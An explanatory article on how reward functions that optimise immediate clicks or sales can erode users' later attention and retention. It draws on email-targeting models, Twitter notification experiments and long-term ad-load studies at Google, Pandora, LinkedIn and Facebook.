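# Reward functions and long-horizon judgement: how optimising for immediate response can reduce future attention and retention

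## What is a reward function, and what does it measure when the goal is a click or a sale?

A reward function is a rule that scores each outcome of an automated system's actions. These scores are called the reward signal, and training adjusts the system so that its later choices score higher. Businesses use such systems to decide which advertisement a visitor sees, which subscriber gets a discount, which video plays next and how a chatbot words a reply. The score usually records a conversion, which is an immediate response that the business counts as success, such as a click, purchase or sign-up.

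Today's choice can also raise or lower the same person's later attention, which is their willingness to look at and act on what a sender shows them. It can affect retention, which is whether they are still a user or customer after a stated time. A score that counts only the first day or week leaves out these later effects. This omission can matter very little or a good deal.

### One email, from data to update

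Suppose a retailer's software must decide which subscribers receive a promotional email. It starts from records of earlier mailings. *Uplift Regression* (2019) analyses one public set of such records, covering 64,000 customers who had bought something in the previous twelve months. The retailer that collected them randomly chose a third of the customers to receive an email about men's merchandise and another third to receive one about women's merchandise, sent the rest nothing, and tracked the results for two weeks. A model can use data like these to predict how likely each subscriber is to respond, and how much of that response the email causes.

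The prediction then has to become a score. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Targeted Advertising* (2013) works this out for mailings that sold subscriptions to MSN, Microsoft's online service. There are four kinds of recipient: those who will buy whether or not they get the mailing, those who will never buy, those whom the mailing persuades, and those whom it puts off. Let a mailing cost c and a subscription bring in r. Mailing someone gains, on average, r times the share who always buy or whom the mailing persuades, minus c. Leaving that person alone gains r times the share who always buy or whom a mailing would have put off. The always-buyers appear on both sides and cancel, so the firm should mail when

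(share persuaded − share put off) × r > c

If an email costs one cent to send and a sale is worth €20, sending breaks even when, for every 2,000 recipients, the email persuades one more person to buy than it puts off. Any larger margin makes sending profitable by this formula, which has no term for recipients who buy nothing today and stop reading the retailer's emails.

Some mailing systems use a cruder score, the likelihood of a response. *Macro-optimization of email recommendation response rates* (2016) recommends sending only to the users most likely to respond, partly because a sender with a poor response rate can lose customers and end up on an email provider's blacklist. This keeps volume down, but it also puts always-buyers, who would buy without the email, near the top of the list.

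*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the last steps, the choice and the update, for Twitter's push notifications, the alerts that appear on a phone's screen. At intervals, the software skipped users who had already received the day's maximum, ranked the posts it could send to each of the others and selected one. The version then in use sent the alert if the predicted probability of an open exceeded a threshold. The log recorded a 1 if the user opened the alert and a 0 if not, and these values are the reward signal. The system the team built also used each day's log to correct the next day's predictions.

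### Adding up rewards over time

A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action: send or don't send, given this user and this message. To compare policies, engineers add up the rewards that follow from a given moment, usually counting later ones for less. The sum is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Each R is the reward in one period. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one period later counts relative to the same reward now.

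An invented three-week example shows what γ does. A shop can send discount emails every day, which sell well at first but less over time, or one email a week, which sells steadily. The reward is profit per customer, in euros.

| Policy | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.5 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily discounts | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 16.12 |
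| One email a week | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12.25 | 18.97 |

At γ = 0.9 the daily policy earns 10 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 2 = 16.12, which is less than the weekly policy earns. The ranking reverses at γ = 0.6. Customers behave the same way in all three right-hand columns, which differ only in γ, the weight that someone has to choose for the future.

Setting γ to 0 gives myopic optimisation, which chooses the action with the best immediate reward and ignores its effect on later rewards. This still gives the best total reward when actions don't affect later rewards, but it is poorly suited to notifications. O'Brien and colleagues point out that sending an alert always has some chance of producing an open, while not sending one has none, so the best myopic policy is to send every time. They instead optimised the discounted number of future opens, with γ above 0.

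Because discounting compounds, even a factor of 0.9 per day cuts a reward thirty days away to about 4% of its full value. O'Brien and colleagues concede that if the real aim is for people still to be using the service a year from now, the true factor may be very close to 1, and that a factor that high is challenging to measure and optimise.

Pavan Kunchala's article *From Content Factory to Capital Allocator* (2026), published by the operations research society INFORMS, argues that marketing software repeatedly solves a single-period problem, although the effects of each contact with a customer carry over to the next. Kunchala proposes that firms model the customer's state (engagement, fatigue, price sensitivity), the action taken, the profit it brings and how it changes the customer's state. The article is a practitioner's argument and offers no data, so it cannot show how much firms lose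 by doing otherwise.

### Why firms score the click

Firms have decent reasons for scoring conversions. Results come quickly. Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2020) note in *An RNN-Survival Model to Decide Email Send Times* that people who open an email mostly do so soon after it arrives. Clicks and opens are also plentiful, and each one belongs to a particular message, so there is little argument about what caused it.

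Retention has none of these advantages. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe return visits at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. Among users who were active on at most one day in each of two weeks, only about 4% were active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. A model trained on this signal has very few successes to learn from, and each comes after many recommendations.

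*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) compares improving retention to playing Go, where the result comes at the end and doesn't show which moves led to it. Events outside the app also affect whether a person comes back. Even the next visit, which is about the earliest sign of retention, usually comes several hours later, while watch time is available immediately.

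Attention is harder still to score, because it shows up only as a shift in how readily people respond to later messages.

### Tests that pick winners

Most firms judge a proposed change by an A/B test. They split users at random into two groups, show one group the existing version and the other the new one, and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

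A test produces many measurements that often disagree, so an organisation needs an overall evaluation criterion, a single score for deciding whether a change was an improvement. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The team added extra links to advertisements, aiming to raise revenue per user without degrading key measures of engagement. Revenue rose, but the user measures worsened, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team then showed fewer ads per search to offset the extra space, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with no measurable harm to users.

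The criterion has to be measurable within a short period, perhaps two weeks, and still predict long-term success. Kohavi and Longbotham call finding such a measure the hard part. Profit fails because a price rise increases it immediately but may drive customers away later. The number of searches also fails, because a worse search engine makes people search more before they find an answer. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer sessions per user, which counts how often people come back. But this measure needs more users than others to detect a change of the same size, and running the test for longer doesn't make it more precise as it does a click rate. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes the criterion as something "believed to causally impact long-term objectives", which rightly presents the causal link as a belief.

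A guardrail metric is a measurement that must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much the main score improves. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how Spotify uses them. In their example, the team hopes to increase the minutes of music people play and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, in case music grows at the podcasts' expense. A change passes only if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail passes its own test, and further checks find no unexpected harm or faults in the experiment. The guardrail test starts from the assumption that the metric has fallen by the full permitted margin. The data must rule that out, so an inconclusive result fails. However, guardrails are measured only during the test, so they can't detect harm that begins after it ends.

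Online platforms test changes in short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. The specialists agreed that platforms cannot run ordinary tests long enough to observe the quarterly or annual results they care about. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also notes that firms often launch lasting changes on short-term evidence.

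An organisation can become a myopic optimiser without using a learning algorithm. For example, a team might write every email by hand, test two versions for a week and keep whichever sells more. This test gives full weight to sales within the week and none to later sales. If the team does this every week for two years, its emails will have drifted towards whatever sells best within seven days, much as if software had optimised them with a discount factor of 0 beyond the first week.

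The drift need not do harm. Most of the specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted did not see sign reversals, where a change looks good in the test but turns out bad later or the other way round, as a common problem. They cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Reversals occur mostly with changes to how a ranking treats content quality, aggressive selling inside games, and some pricing tests. This is reassuring for most small changes, but less so for a system whose whole job is to choose prices, offers or content, and two months is not long. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

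The direct remedy is a holdout, a randomly chosen group from which the firm withholds a change for a long time so that it can measure the lasting effect. But engineers must maintain the old version, and if the change is good, the people in the holdout go without it. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing changes in stages, warns that people learn nothing from most long holdouts, and advises running one only where there is a clear reason to expect behaviour to change over time.

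### Three meanings of "future value"

People in this field say they care about long-term value, but the term can mean at least three things: the firm's later revenue, the user's continued use of the product, or the user's own benefit. These often rise and fall together, because people tend to keep using products that help them and firms earn money from people who stay. But a price rise can increase revenue for years while reducing the number of customers. A forgotten subscription brings in revenue without any use. A person who finds a flat through a property site benefits from it and then stops visiting.

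Retention figures are especially easy to misread as evidence of benefit. Kohavi and Longbotham mention that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more of both and are also the least likely to leave.

The Twitter experiment shows that open rate and daily use can move in opposite directions. For 33 days, O'Brien and colleagues compared several notification policies with the existing threshold rule. Sending every notification up to the usual daily limit increased the number sent by 17% and cut the open rate by 12%, but the number of people using Twitter each day rose by 0.41%. The best of the policies that took later opens into account sent 6% fewer notifications than the threshold rule, had an 8% higher open rate and raised daily use by 0.20%. Two stricter versions sent about 13% fewer notifications,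 and daily use fell slightly.

Sending every notification produced the most daily use. Part of that gain arises because anyone who opens a notification counts as active that day, and a month may be too short for irritated users to switch notifications off. The more selective policies had higher open rates, which the team reads as a sign of relevance. Neither metric measures whether people were glad to be interrupted, and the researchers caution that opening a notification "does not guarantee that the user is deriving value" from it.

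## How can getting more response today reduce response later?

A message that gets a response today can make the same person less likely to respond next month. This happens in several ways, which differ in how soon the response rate falls and whether the sender can reverse the fall.

### Learned inattention

People decide whether to open a message before they know what is in it, so they judge it by earlier ones. Suppose a shop sends one email a week about something most recipients want to know. It then adds two weaker emails, because each still sells something. The average email is now less useful, so recipients open fewer of them and miss some of the good ones, which they can't reliably identify in advance.

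*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) presents an economic model of this behaviour. A recipient gets n messages and examines φ of them at random, so each has a φ/n chance of being examined. The recipient chooses φ by weighing the effort of examining one more message against its average expected benefit. A sender who would earn π from an examined message, and pays γ to send it, does so whenever (φ/n) × π exceeds γ. If γ is close to zero, even senders with very little to offer send messages. Raising γ deters these senders and improves the average message, so people may examine more messages.

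The recipients in this model already know the average quality, so the model can't be used to estimate how quickly real people learn. Recovery may well be slower than decline, since someone who has stopped opening a shop's emails won't notice that the emails have improved. Researchers call it "ads blindness" when people learn to ignore advertisements in this way.

### Lost trust

When a reader clicks on a misleading headline, the software records a success before the reader finds that the article doesn't match it. The reader then trusts the sender's later headlines less, including the accurate ones. Meanwhile, a system that learns from clicks learns to write more misleading headlines.

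There is less evidence for this mechanism than its familiarity suggests. The Reuters Institute's *Walking the notification tightrope* (2025), a survey chapter on news alerts in eight countries, quotes a British reader who complains of misleading headlines, and concludes that people don't value alerts with sensationalised headlines. It doesn't measure how much less such readers click afterwards.

### Opting out

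Someone who ignores a message might open the next one, but not if they have unsubscribed, switched off notifications or deleted the app. In the Reuters Institute survey, 79% of respondents received no news alerts in an average week, and 43% of those, about a third of everyone asked, said they had actively disabled them. Many said they got too many alerts or didn't find them useful, although some found the news distressing. The Times of London sends no more than four alerts a day because it knows that sending more can lead to a spike in people uninstalling its app.

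*Push Notifications*, Yan's overview of papers by technology companies, explains that an ordinary log can make low message volume look like a cause of unsubscribing, because people who unsubscribe early have received few messages. Pinterest's engineers avoided this problem by randomly assigning each user a weekly maximum number of notifications and studying the effect of that maximum instead of the number sent.

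An example with invented numbers shows how long the damage from opting out can stay hidden. One email a week earns a shop 5 cents per subscriber, and 0.2% of subscribers leave each week. Three emails a week earn 12 cents, and 1% leave. Over a four-week test, the revenue per person subscribed at the start is:

One email: 5 × (1 + 0.998 + 0.998² + 0.998³) ≈ 20 cents

Three emails: 12 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) ≈ 47 cents

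Three emails win easily. If the shop carries on until everyone has left, the same sums become:

lifetime revenue = weekly revenue ÷ weekly leaving rate

With one email a week, 0.2% of subscribers leave each week, so the average subscriber stays for 500 weeks and, at $0.05 a week, brings in $25. With three emails a week, 1% leave each week, so the average subscriber stays for 100 weeks and, at $0.12 a week, brings in $12.

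| | One email a week | Three emails a week |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a four-week test | 20 cents | 47 cents |
| Subscribers lost in the test | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Subscribers remaining after 109 weeks | 80% | 33% |
| Total revenue after 109 weeks | $4.90 | $7.99 |
| Lifetime revenue | $25 | $12 |

Sending three emails earns more each week for about 109 weeks, even though the list shrinks. After that, the larger list earns more each week, but it is $3.09 behind in total and takes until about week 306, nearly six years from the start, to catch up. A manager who chose three emails could therefore have five good annual reviews before total earnings showed that the other choice was better.

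But in the test, more subscribers left when they got three emails a week. If a subscriber who gets one email a week is worth $25, sending two extra emails for a single week earns 7 cents per subscriber but drives away an additional 0.8% of subscribers, which costs 0.8% × $25 = 20 cents per subscriber. Three emails a week would be the better policy only if fewer than 0.48% of subscribers left each week.

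This calculation assumes that subscribers leave at a constant rate. If the people who dislike frequent emails all leave in the first month and the rest don't mind them, three emails could still earn more. It also assumes that people who unsubscribe never buy again. Yan explains that Pinterest's engineers instead predicted how active a user would be in the fifth week after unsubscribing, and counted only the lost activity against the emails. The lifetime totals also count a dollar in ten years the same as a dollar today, so a shop that discounted later revenue enough would choose three emails.

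### Satiation

People can tire of a message without thinking any worse of the sender. A reminder to practise Spanish works less well the fourth time than the first, but regains some of its effect after a few weeks' rest. Yan describes how Duolingo, the language-learning app, allows for this when choosing the wording of its reminders. It lowers the score of any wording the learner has seen recently, by a penalty that shrinks as the days pass. The full method, which also corrected for some wordings suiting only some learners, raised daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%.

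Satiation can also reduce how often someone uses a whole service. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a person's rate of use rises when recommendations are good enough to outweigh a natural tendency to drift away, and otherwise falls. These effects alone would let good recommendations increase use forever, so the model adds a level of interest, between 0 and 1, that long stretches of use deplete. As a result, someone can use a service less after a long run of items they liked.

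Because of diminishing returns, the next success also matters more for some users than for others. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) examines a job-matching platform where users with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while additional matches did little to keep users who already had plenty. Maximising the total number of matches does not prioritise the first group. When the platform raised the ranking of users at risk of leaving, fewer of them left, but the difference was not statistically significant.

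### Purchases brought forward

A discount can bring forward sales that would have happened later anyway. Suppose a shop sells 100 bags of coffee a week at $10. It cuts the price to $8 for one week and sells 150. The next week it sells only 50 at full price, because regular customers have stocked up. Revenue over the two weeks is $1,700, compared with $2,000 without the offer. A test that ended after the first week would show a 50% rise in sales and a 20% rise in revenue.

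No one in this example has lost interest or left, and next month's sales may be normal. The error comes from counting sales for too short a time, so a slightly longer test can find it. Repeated offers may do more lasting harm. Kunchala's article for INFORMS describes loyal customers who keep receiving discounts because they respond so reliably, and who learn to wait for the next one. This is plausible, but the article gives no data for this or its other claims.

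### When several teams write to the same customer

A large retailer might have separate teams for clothing, groceries and its loyalty scheme, each with its own sales target and all emailing the same people. Suppose two more teams at the shop that sends one email a week each add an email for a single week. With the invented figures above and the effects split equally, each new team records an extra 3.5 cents per subscriber but also drives away 0.4% of the list, which costs 10 cents per subscriber in future sales. That cost falls on the team that was already writing every week, so both new teams can truthfully report a success even though the firm loses money.

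Anderson and de Palma describe a consumer's attention as a common property resource, like a fishing ground many boats share. A sender considers the profit from its own message but not the other messages it crowds out. Recipients who screen out messages likewise ignore the profit that senders lose. For this reason, letting people opt out is better in the model than banning unsolicited calls altogether, but the model also predicts that too many people will opt out.

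Competition for attention can make every sender worse off. In a related model by Anderson and de Palma, senders engage in "shouting to be heard", and each extra message gives its sender another chance of being noticed. All of them would prefer less shouting, and a higher cost of sending can leave them all better off. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, gives another reason for making messages more expensive to send: it shifts screening from the recipients to the senders, who know what the messages contain.

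A single owner of a channel can also limit the messages sent through it. A television channel has good reason to restrict its advertising breaks, because too many drive away the viewers that advertisers pay for. A firm can limit its own teams' messages by putting one person in charge of how often it contacts each customer. No one has that authority over a whole inbox, so a shop that halves its own emails gets only part of the benefit.

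### How engagement can rise until a user quits

In the cases so far, the sender would eventually see the problem as response fell. But in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a platform on which engagement keeps rising until the user quits. They compare the user to a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will take the bowl away.

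Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
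- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each wastes time worth W. Adding the two parts together gives:

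expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p makes the session longer and the user worse off. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if it expects the visit to do more harm than good. With invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | User's expected utility |
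|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform kept increasing p, sessions would lengthen from 10 items to 15, and then users would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with exactly zero utility, on the point of quitting. Users with better uses for their time have a higher W and quit sooner, so a platform with a varied audience would probably lose people gradually.

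The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so it treats a long session as a sign of satisfaction. This is sometimes correct, because better content lengthens sessions. But moreish content does too, and session length alone can't distinguish the two. Sessions can also lengthen because content takes longer to deliver less, as when a site offers a long series of instructional videos in place of one short one. If no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same, however, maximising session length gives users nearly the best result available.

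Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

The paper doesn't test its theoretical model on a real platform. The model assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will turn out, and it leaves out how addiction changes what they want later. People who misjudge their visits might keep returning to an app that makes them worse off, and its retention figures would still look good.

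### Choosing what to show when users can leave

Engineers often model recommendation as a bandit problem, in which software repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the reward and learns which option gives the highest reward. In the standard version, the software's choices affect the rewards but not how long the user stays. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, users click on a recommendation with probability P and then stay for another. Those who don't click leave for good with probability Λ.

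When all users have the same tastes, the best policy always recommends the category with the highest value of

P ÷ (Λ × (1 − P))

The top of this fraction is the average reward per recommendation and the bottom is the rate of leaving, as in the email formula. Suppose users click on celebrity news 50% of the time, and half of those who don't click leave. They click on local news 40% of the time, and a tenth of those who don't click leave. The formula gives 2 clicks per user for celebrity news and about 6.7 for local news, but a myopic system would choose celebrity news because its click rate is higher.

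With two kinds of user, the software must also work out which kind each user is. In the paper's example, users leave the first time they don't click. The best policy starts with the category that suits the more common kind of user, then switches to the other at around the seventh recommendation. The new category is still slightly less likely to get the next click at that point, at about 38% against 39%. But the users who like it best would stay longest, and anyone who has lasted this long is a little more likely to be one of them. In this example, switching gains almost nothing, adding fewer than two clicks per 100,000 users compared with never switching.

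The gain can be much larger. In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) also assume that a user leaves after one disliked item. In their example, all users like one category about 80% of the time. Half of the users like a second category 95% of the time, and the other half like it only 10% of the time. The myopic policy always recommends the first category and gets about 4 likes per user. The best policy always recommends the second and gets about 9.6, because the half who favour it like 19 items on average before leaving. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the gap between the two policies can be arbitrarily large.

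The divisive policy also drives away nearly half the audience at the first recommendation, while the myopic policy loses a fifth. Maximising total future reward can therefore mean losing many users, and a firm that cares about each of them would need a different objective.

### When there is no trade-off

Getting more response today doesn't necessarily reduce response later. If an action is useful to the recipient, the response and the benefit rise together. Even someone who rarely visits can welcome a message. According to Yan, when Pinterest began setting email volumes individually, people who had been active on only one to three days in the past four weeks received more emails, clicked on more of them and visited more often. The most active users received fewer emails, and their activity did not fall significantly.

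A patient platform can also avoid trading engagement against users' interests. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) shows that a system which optimises engagement can serve users badly. It then analyses a policy that recommends popular items alongside riskier ones that a few users will love. As the platform's discount factor approaches 1, this policy comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and users, because the platform has time to learn what each person loves and to benefit from knowing it.

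Some actions build a habit, so a response today makes another tomorrow more likely. Publishers told the Reuters Institute that news alerts build such a habit, which leads to loyalty and eventually to paying for news. They may be right, but people who accept alerts tend to be keen on news already, so their loyalty is weak evidence that alerts make readers loyal.

Finally, users may have no alternative. A passenger who depends on the only rail operator's app will keep opening it however many promotions it contains. The operator can then add promotions without losing users, though passengers may still learn to ignore them. Retention stays high because passengers can't switch, and each extra promotion may make them worse off.

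## How much do users turn away when they are shown more advertising?

Firms can measure these effects most directly in advertising, because a platform controls ad load, the share of what a user sees that is advertising. It can give randomly chosen users a higher or lower ad load for months and watch what they do.

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break an ad-funded platform's revenue into four parts:

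revenue = visits × ads per visit × clicks per ad × price per click

Adding ads immediately increases the number users are shown. Users can then visit less, or keep visiting but develop ads blindness, becoming less willing to look at ads. Google's researchers call the opposite change "sightedness", when good experiences make people more willing to look at ads. If the ads stop working, advertisers may leave too, lowering the price per click.

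### Separating what users have learned from what they see today

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate what users have learned. Suppose one group sees four ads on a page and another sees two. The first group will probably click on each ad less often from the first day, because the extra ads are less relevant or sit in worse positions. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on Google's search advertising, explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the change due to learning is often much smaller than this immediate effect. The immediate effect also shifts with the season and with other changes to the system, and even a small shift can hide the learned change. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with statistical models.

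The table illustrates the difficulty with invented figures for clicks per 1,000 ads shown. Version A has two ads and version B has four.

| Group | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees A | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Always sees B | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Normally sees A, but sees B today | 7.0 | 7.4 |

In April, people who have seen B since January click less than people who are seeing it for one day. Both see the same version on the same day, so the difference of 0.2, or about 3%, must come from their past experience. Comparing only the first two groups would not reveal this learning, because the gap between them is 3.0 in both months. Version B happened to do better in April, which offset the loss.

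Google's researchers used two designs to get at this difference. The simpler one adds a post-period:

1. Both groups see A for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group sees B for several months while the other stays on A.
3. Both groups see A again, and any difference that remains comes from what they saw in step 2.

In the invented example, the group that had seen B would now click on about 9.9 ads per thousand, against 10.2 for the other group. Hohnhold and colleagues found that post-periods gave reliable and repeatable measurements. But they produce no result until the months of treatment are over. Researchers also have to measure soon afterwards, because the two groups now see the same ads and will gradually start to behave alike again.

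The second design gives results every day, using a group like the one in the table's last row. Each day, Google drew a new random set of users from a large pool that otherwise saw A, and showed them B for that day only. It then compared these users with the group that saw B all the time. Google's researchers call this the cookie cookie-day comparison because Google identified users by cookies, the small files a website stores in a browser.

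Both designs miss people who stop using the search engine, because those people see no ads, make no clicks and so drop out of the click rate. A firm that wants to know whether ads drive people away also has to count visits. People who clear their cookies or use a second device can also see a mixture of versions, which probably makes learning look smaller than it is.

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), by Microsoft researchers, presents a method for estimating user learning without the additional experiment. The method is easier to use and has more statistical power, but it is limited when a change's effect varies over time for reasons other than learning, a problem that Google's designs avoid.

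### What made Google's users look at ads or ignore them

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to Google's ad system that altered the number of ads or the way the system ranked them. After each change, users' readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described this reasonably well:

learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

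L is the eventual change, which can be a rise or a fall. L differed between the ten cases, but k, the speed of learning, was about the same in all of them. Because the speed is shared, a firm can estimate the final effect from an unfinished test. For example, if half of the change took 60 days, a 90-day test would capture about 65% of the total change, and dividing the measured change by 0.65 would give the total.

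The team's full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), attributes both ad blindness and ad sightedness to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked on, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. A higher ad load does harm largely because a platform that has already placed its best ads has to fill the new spaces with worse ones, much like the shop that added weaker emails.

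This finding rests on few data points, because each one required a study of about three months. The researchers warn that a model can easily fit so little data too closely. They also found the effects of changes to the look of the page much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads. But the link with ad quality weakens the objection that the results merely reflect some peculiarity of browsers that keep their cookies for months, because there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict such a peculiarity.

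The effects were strong on smartphones, and over two years Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50%. The essayist Gwern, in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, quotes the researchers' account of one of these cuts. Google extended it to another 10% of its traffic each week for ten weeks. Each group's click rate jumped as soon as it received the change and then kept climbing. By the end, all the groups saw the same pages but had seen them for different lengths of time, so the differences in their click rates show that users had learned.

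The researchers estimated that users would respond well enough for revenue to rise in the long run. They later reported that the cut had been good for the business, but gave no revenue figures. Gwern points out that they also did not publish the effect on how many people left or how much people searched. The evidence that users learned to notice ads again is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much money Google made from the cut. Google also used the link with quality to build a long-term score for judging later tests.

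### Twenty-one months at Pandora

Pandora, an internet radio service, plays audio ads between songs. From June 2014 to April 2016 it randomly assigned some listeners to three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% were the control group. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people. Pandora couldn't sell every slot, so the group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour and the group with the fewest heard about 2.7.

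The gap in listening between the groups with the most and fewest ads widened for a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Whether Pandora added ads through more breaks or longer ones made little difference, although listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks.

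Economists call the percentage change in use that follows a 1% increase in ad load its elasticity. For hours of listening to Pandora, the elasticity began at about −0.02 and ended at −0.07. After a test of only a month or two, Pandora would have estimated that 10% more ads reduced listening by 0.2%, but the lasting reduction was 0.7%.

Most of the loss came from people opening Pandora less often. Goli and colleagues attribute about 18% of it to less listening on days when people used the service, 42% to fewer days of use, and 40% to people who didn't listen at all in the final month. A team that measured only how long people listened on the days they used Pandora would have missed about four-fifths of the loss.

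The true response was probably a little larger than the measured one. The experiment changed ads only in Pandora's mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening, so people who also listened on the website heard the usual ads there. New listeners also kept joining the groups, and many of them had far less than 21 months of exposure.

Even the long-run loss in listening would not by itself have made the extra ads unprofitable. If ads per hour rise by 10% and listening falls by 0.7%, the total number of ads played still rises by about 9.2%, compared with 9.8% using the short-run figure. A higher ad load also led more people to pay $4.99 a month for the version without ads. Whether Pandora gained overall depends on how ad prices and costs changed. The researchers had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss the implications for company policy.

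A second Pandora experiment changed the ad load of more than seven million users for 18 months. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023), in *Personalized Versioning*, again found that listening took more than a year to level off. Subscriptions levelled off in less than six months, according to the later version of their paper, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*. A firm that measured the results after six months would have seen the whole gain in subscriptions while the loss of listening was still growing.

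### Smaller effects at LinkedIn and Facebook

LinkedIn places ads among the posts in its members' feeds. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine, where six was normal. Each gap was fixed for about a million members in the mobile app. A much larger comparison group usually had the normal gap, with a 0.42% chance of getting a different one. This is LinkedIn's version of Google's daily re-randomisation.

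Over three months, more ads brought in more revenue, fewer clicks per ad and less activity in the feed. The learned effects on clicks and revenue were statistically significant but much smaller than the immediate ones. Total activity fell immediately, then stayed about level, but the number of members who used the feed at all declined over time, probably because the less active members were still adjusting. Daily visitors learn about a change within days, whereas someone who visits once a month may need half a year to see it six times. Yan and colleagues note that most of the long-term effects were still growing when they reported their results.

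Facebook has run a far longer comparison since 2013, showing almost no ads to a random group of users (0.5% of the total in 2022) from the day they join. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much 53,083 users with and without ads valued the service and found no significant difference. In the spring of 2022, the researchers offered each user, across 13 countries, between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. They said the offer might be carried out, so that people had a reason to answer truthfully (the method is described in an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2024). The median user without ads wanted $31.95, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The study would probably have detected a true difference of more than about $3.18.

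But the users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may lead people to other websites, in which case less time wouldn't mean less satisfaction. This is possible, so time is an ambiguous measure. The valuations are also limited, because the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month and so excluded anyone whom ads had driven away permanently. Several of the researchers also worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

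Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, study the same group of ad-free users but reach a different conclusion about value. They estimate that ads reduce use by 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. They work out what payment would reduce use by the same amount, and conclude that ads on Facebook are as bad for the average user as a tax of $0.70 a day. That is about $21 a month, far more than the difference that Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they could have detected. Some of the gap could arise because an average can exceed a median, but the main disagreement is that Goodman and colleagues treat the lost minutes as a sign of how much people dislike ads, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't. Goodman and colleagues worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case, though Meta did not fund their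 paper.

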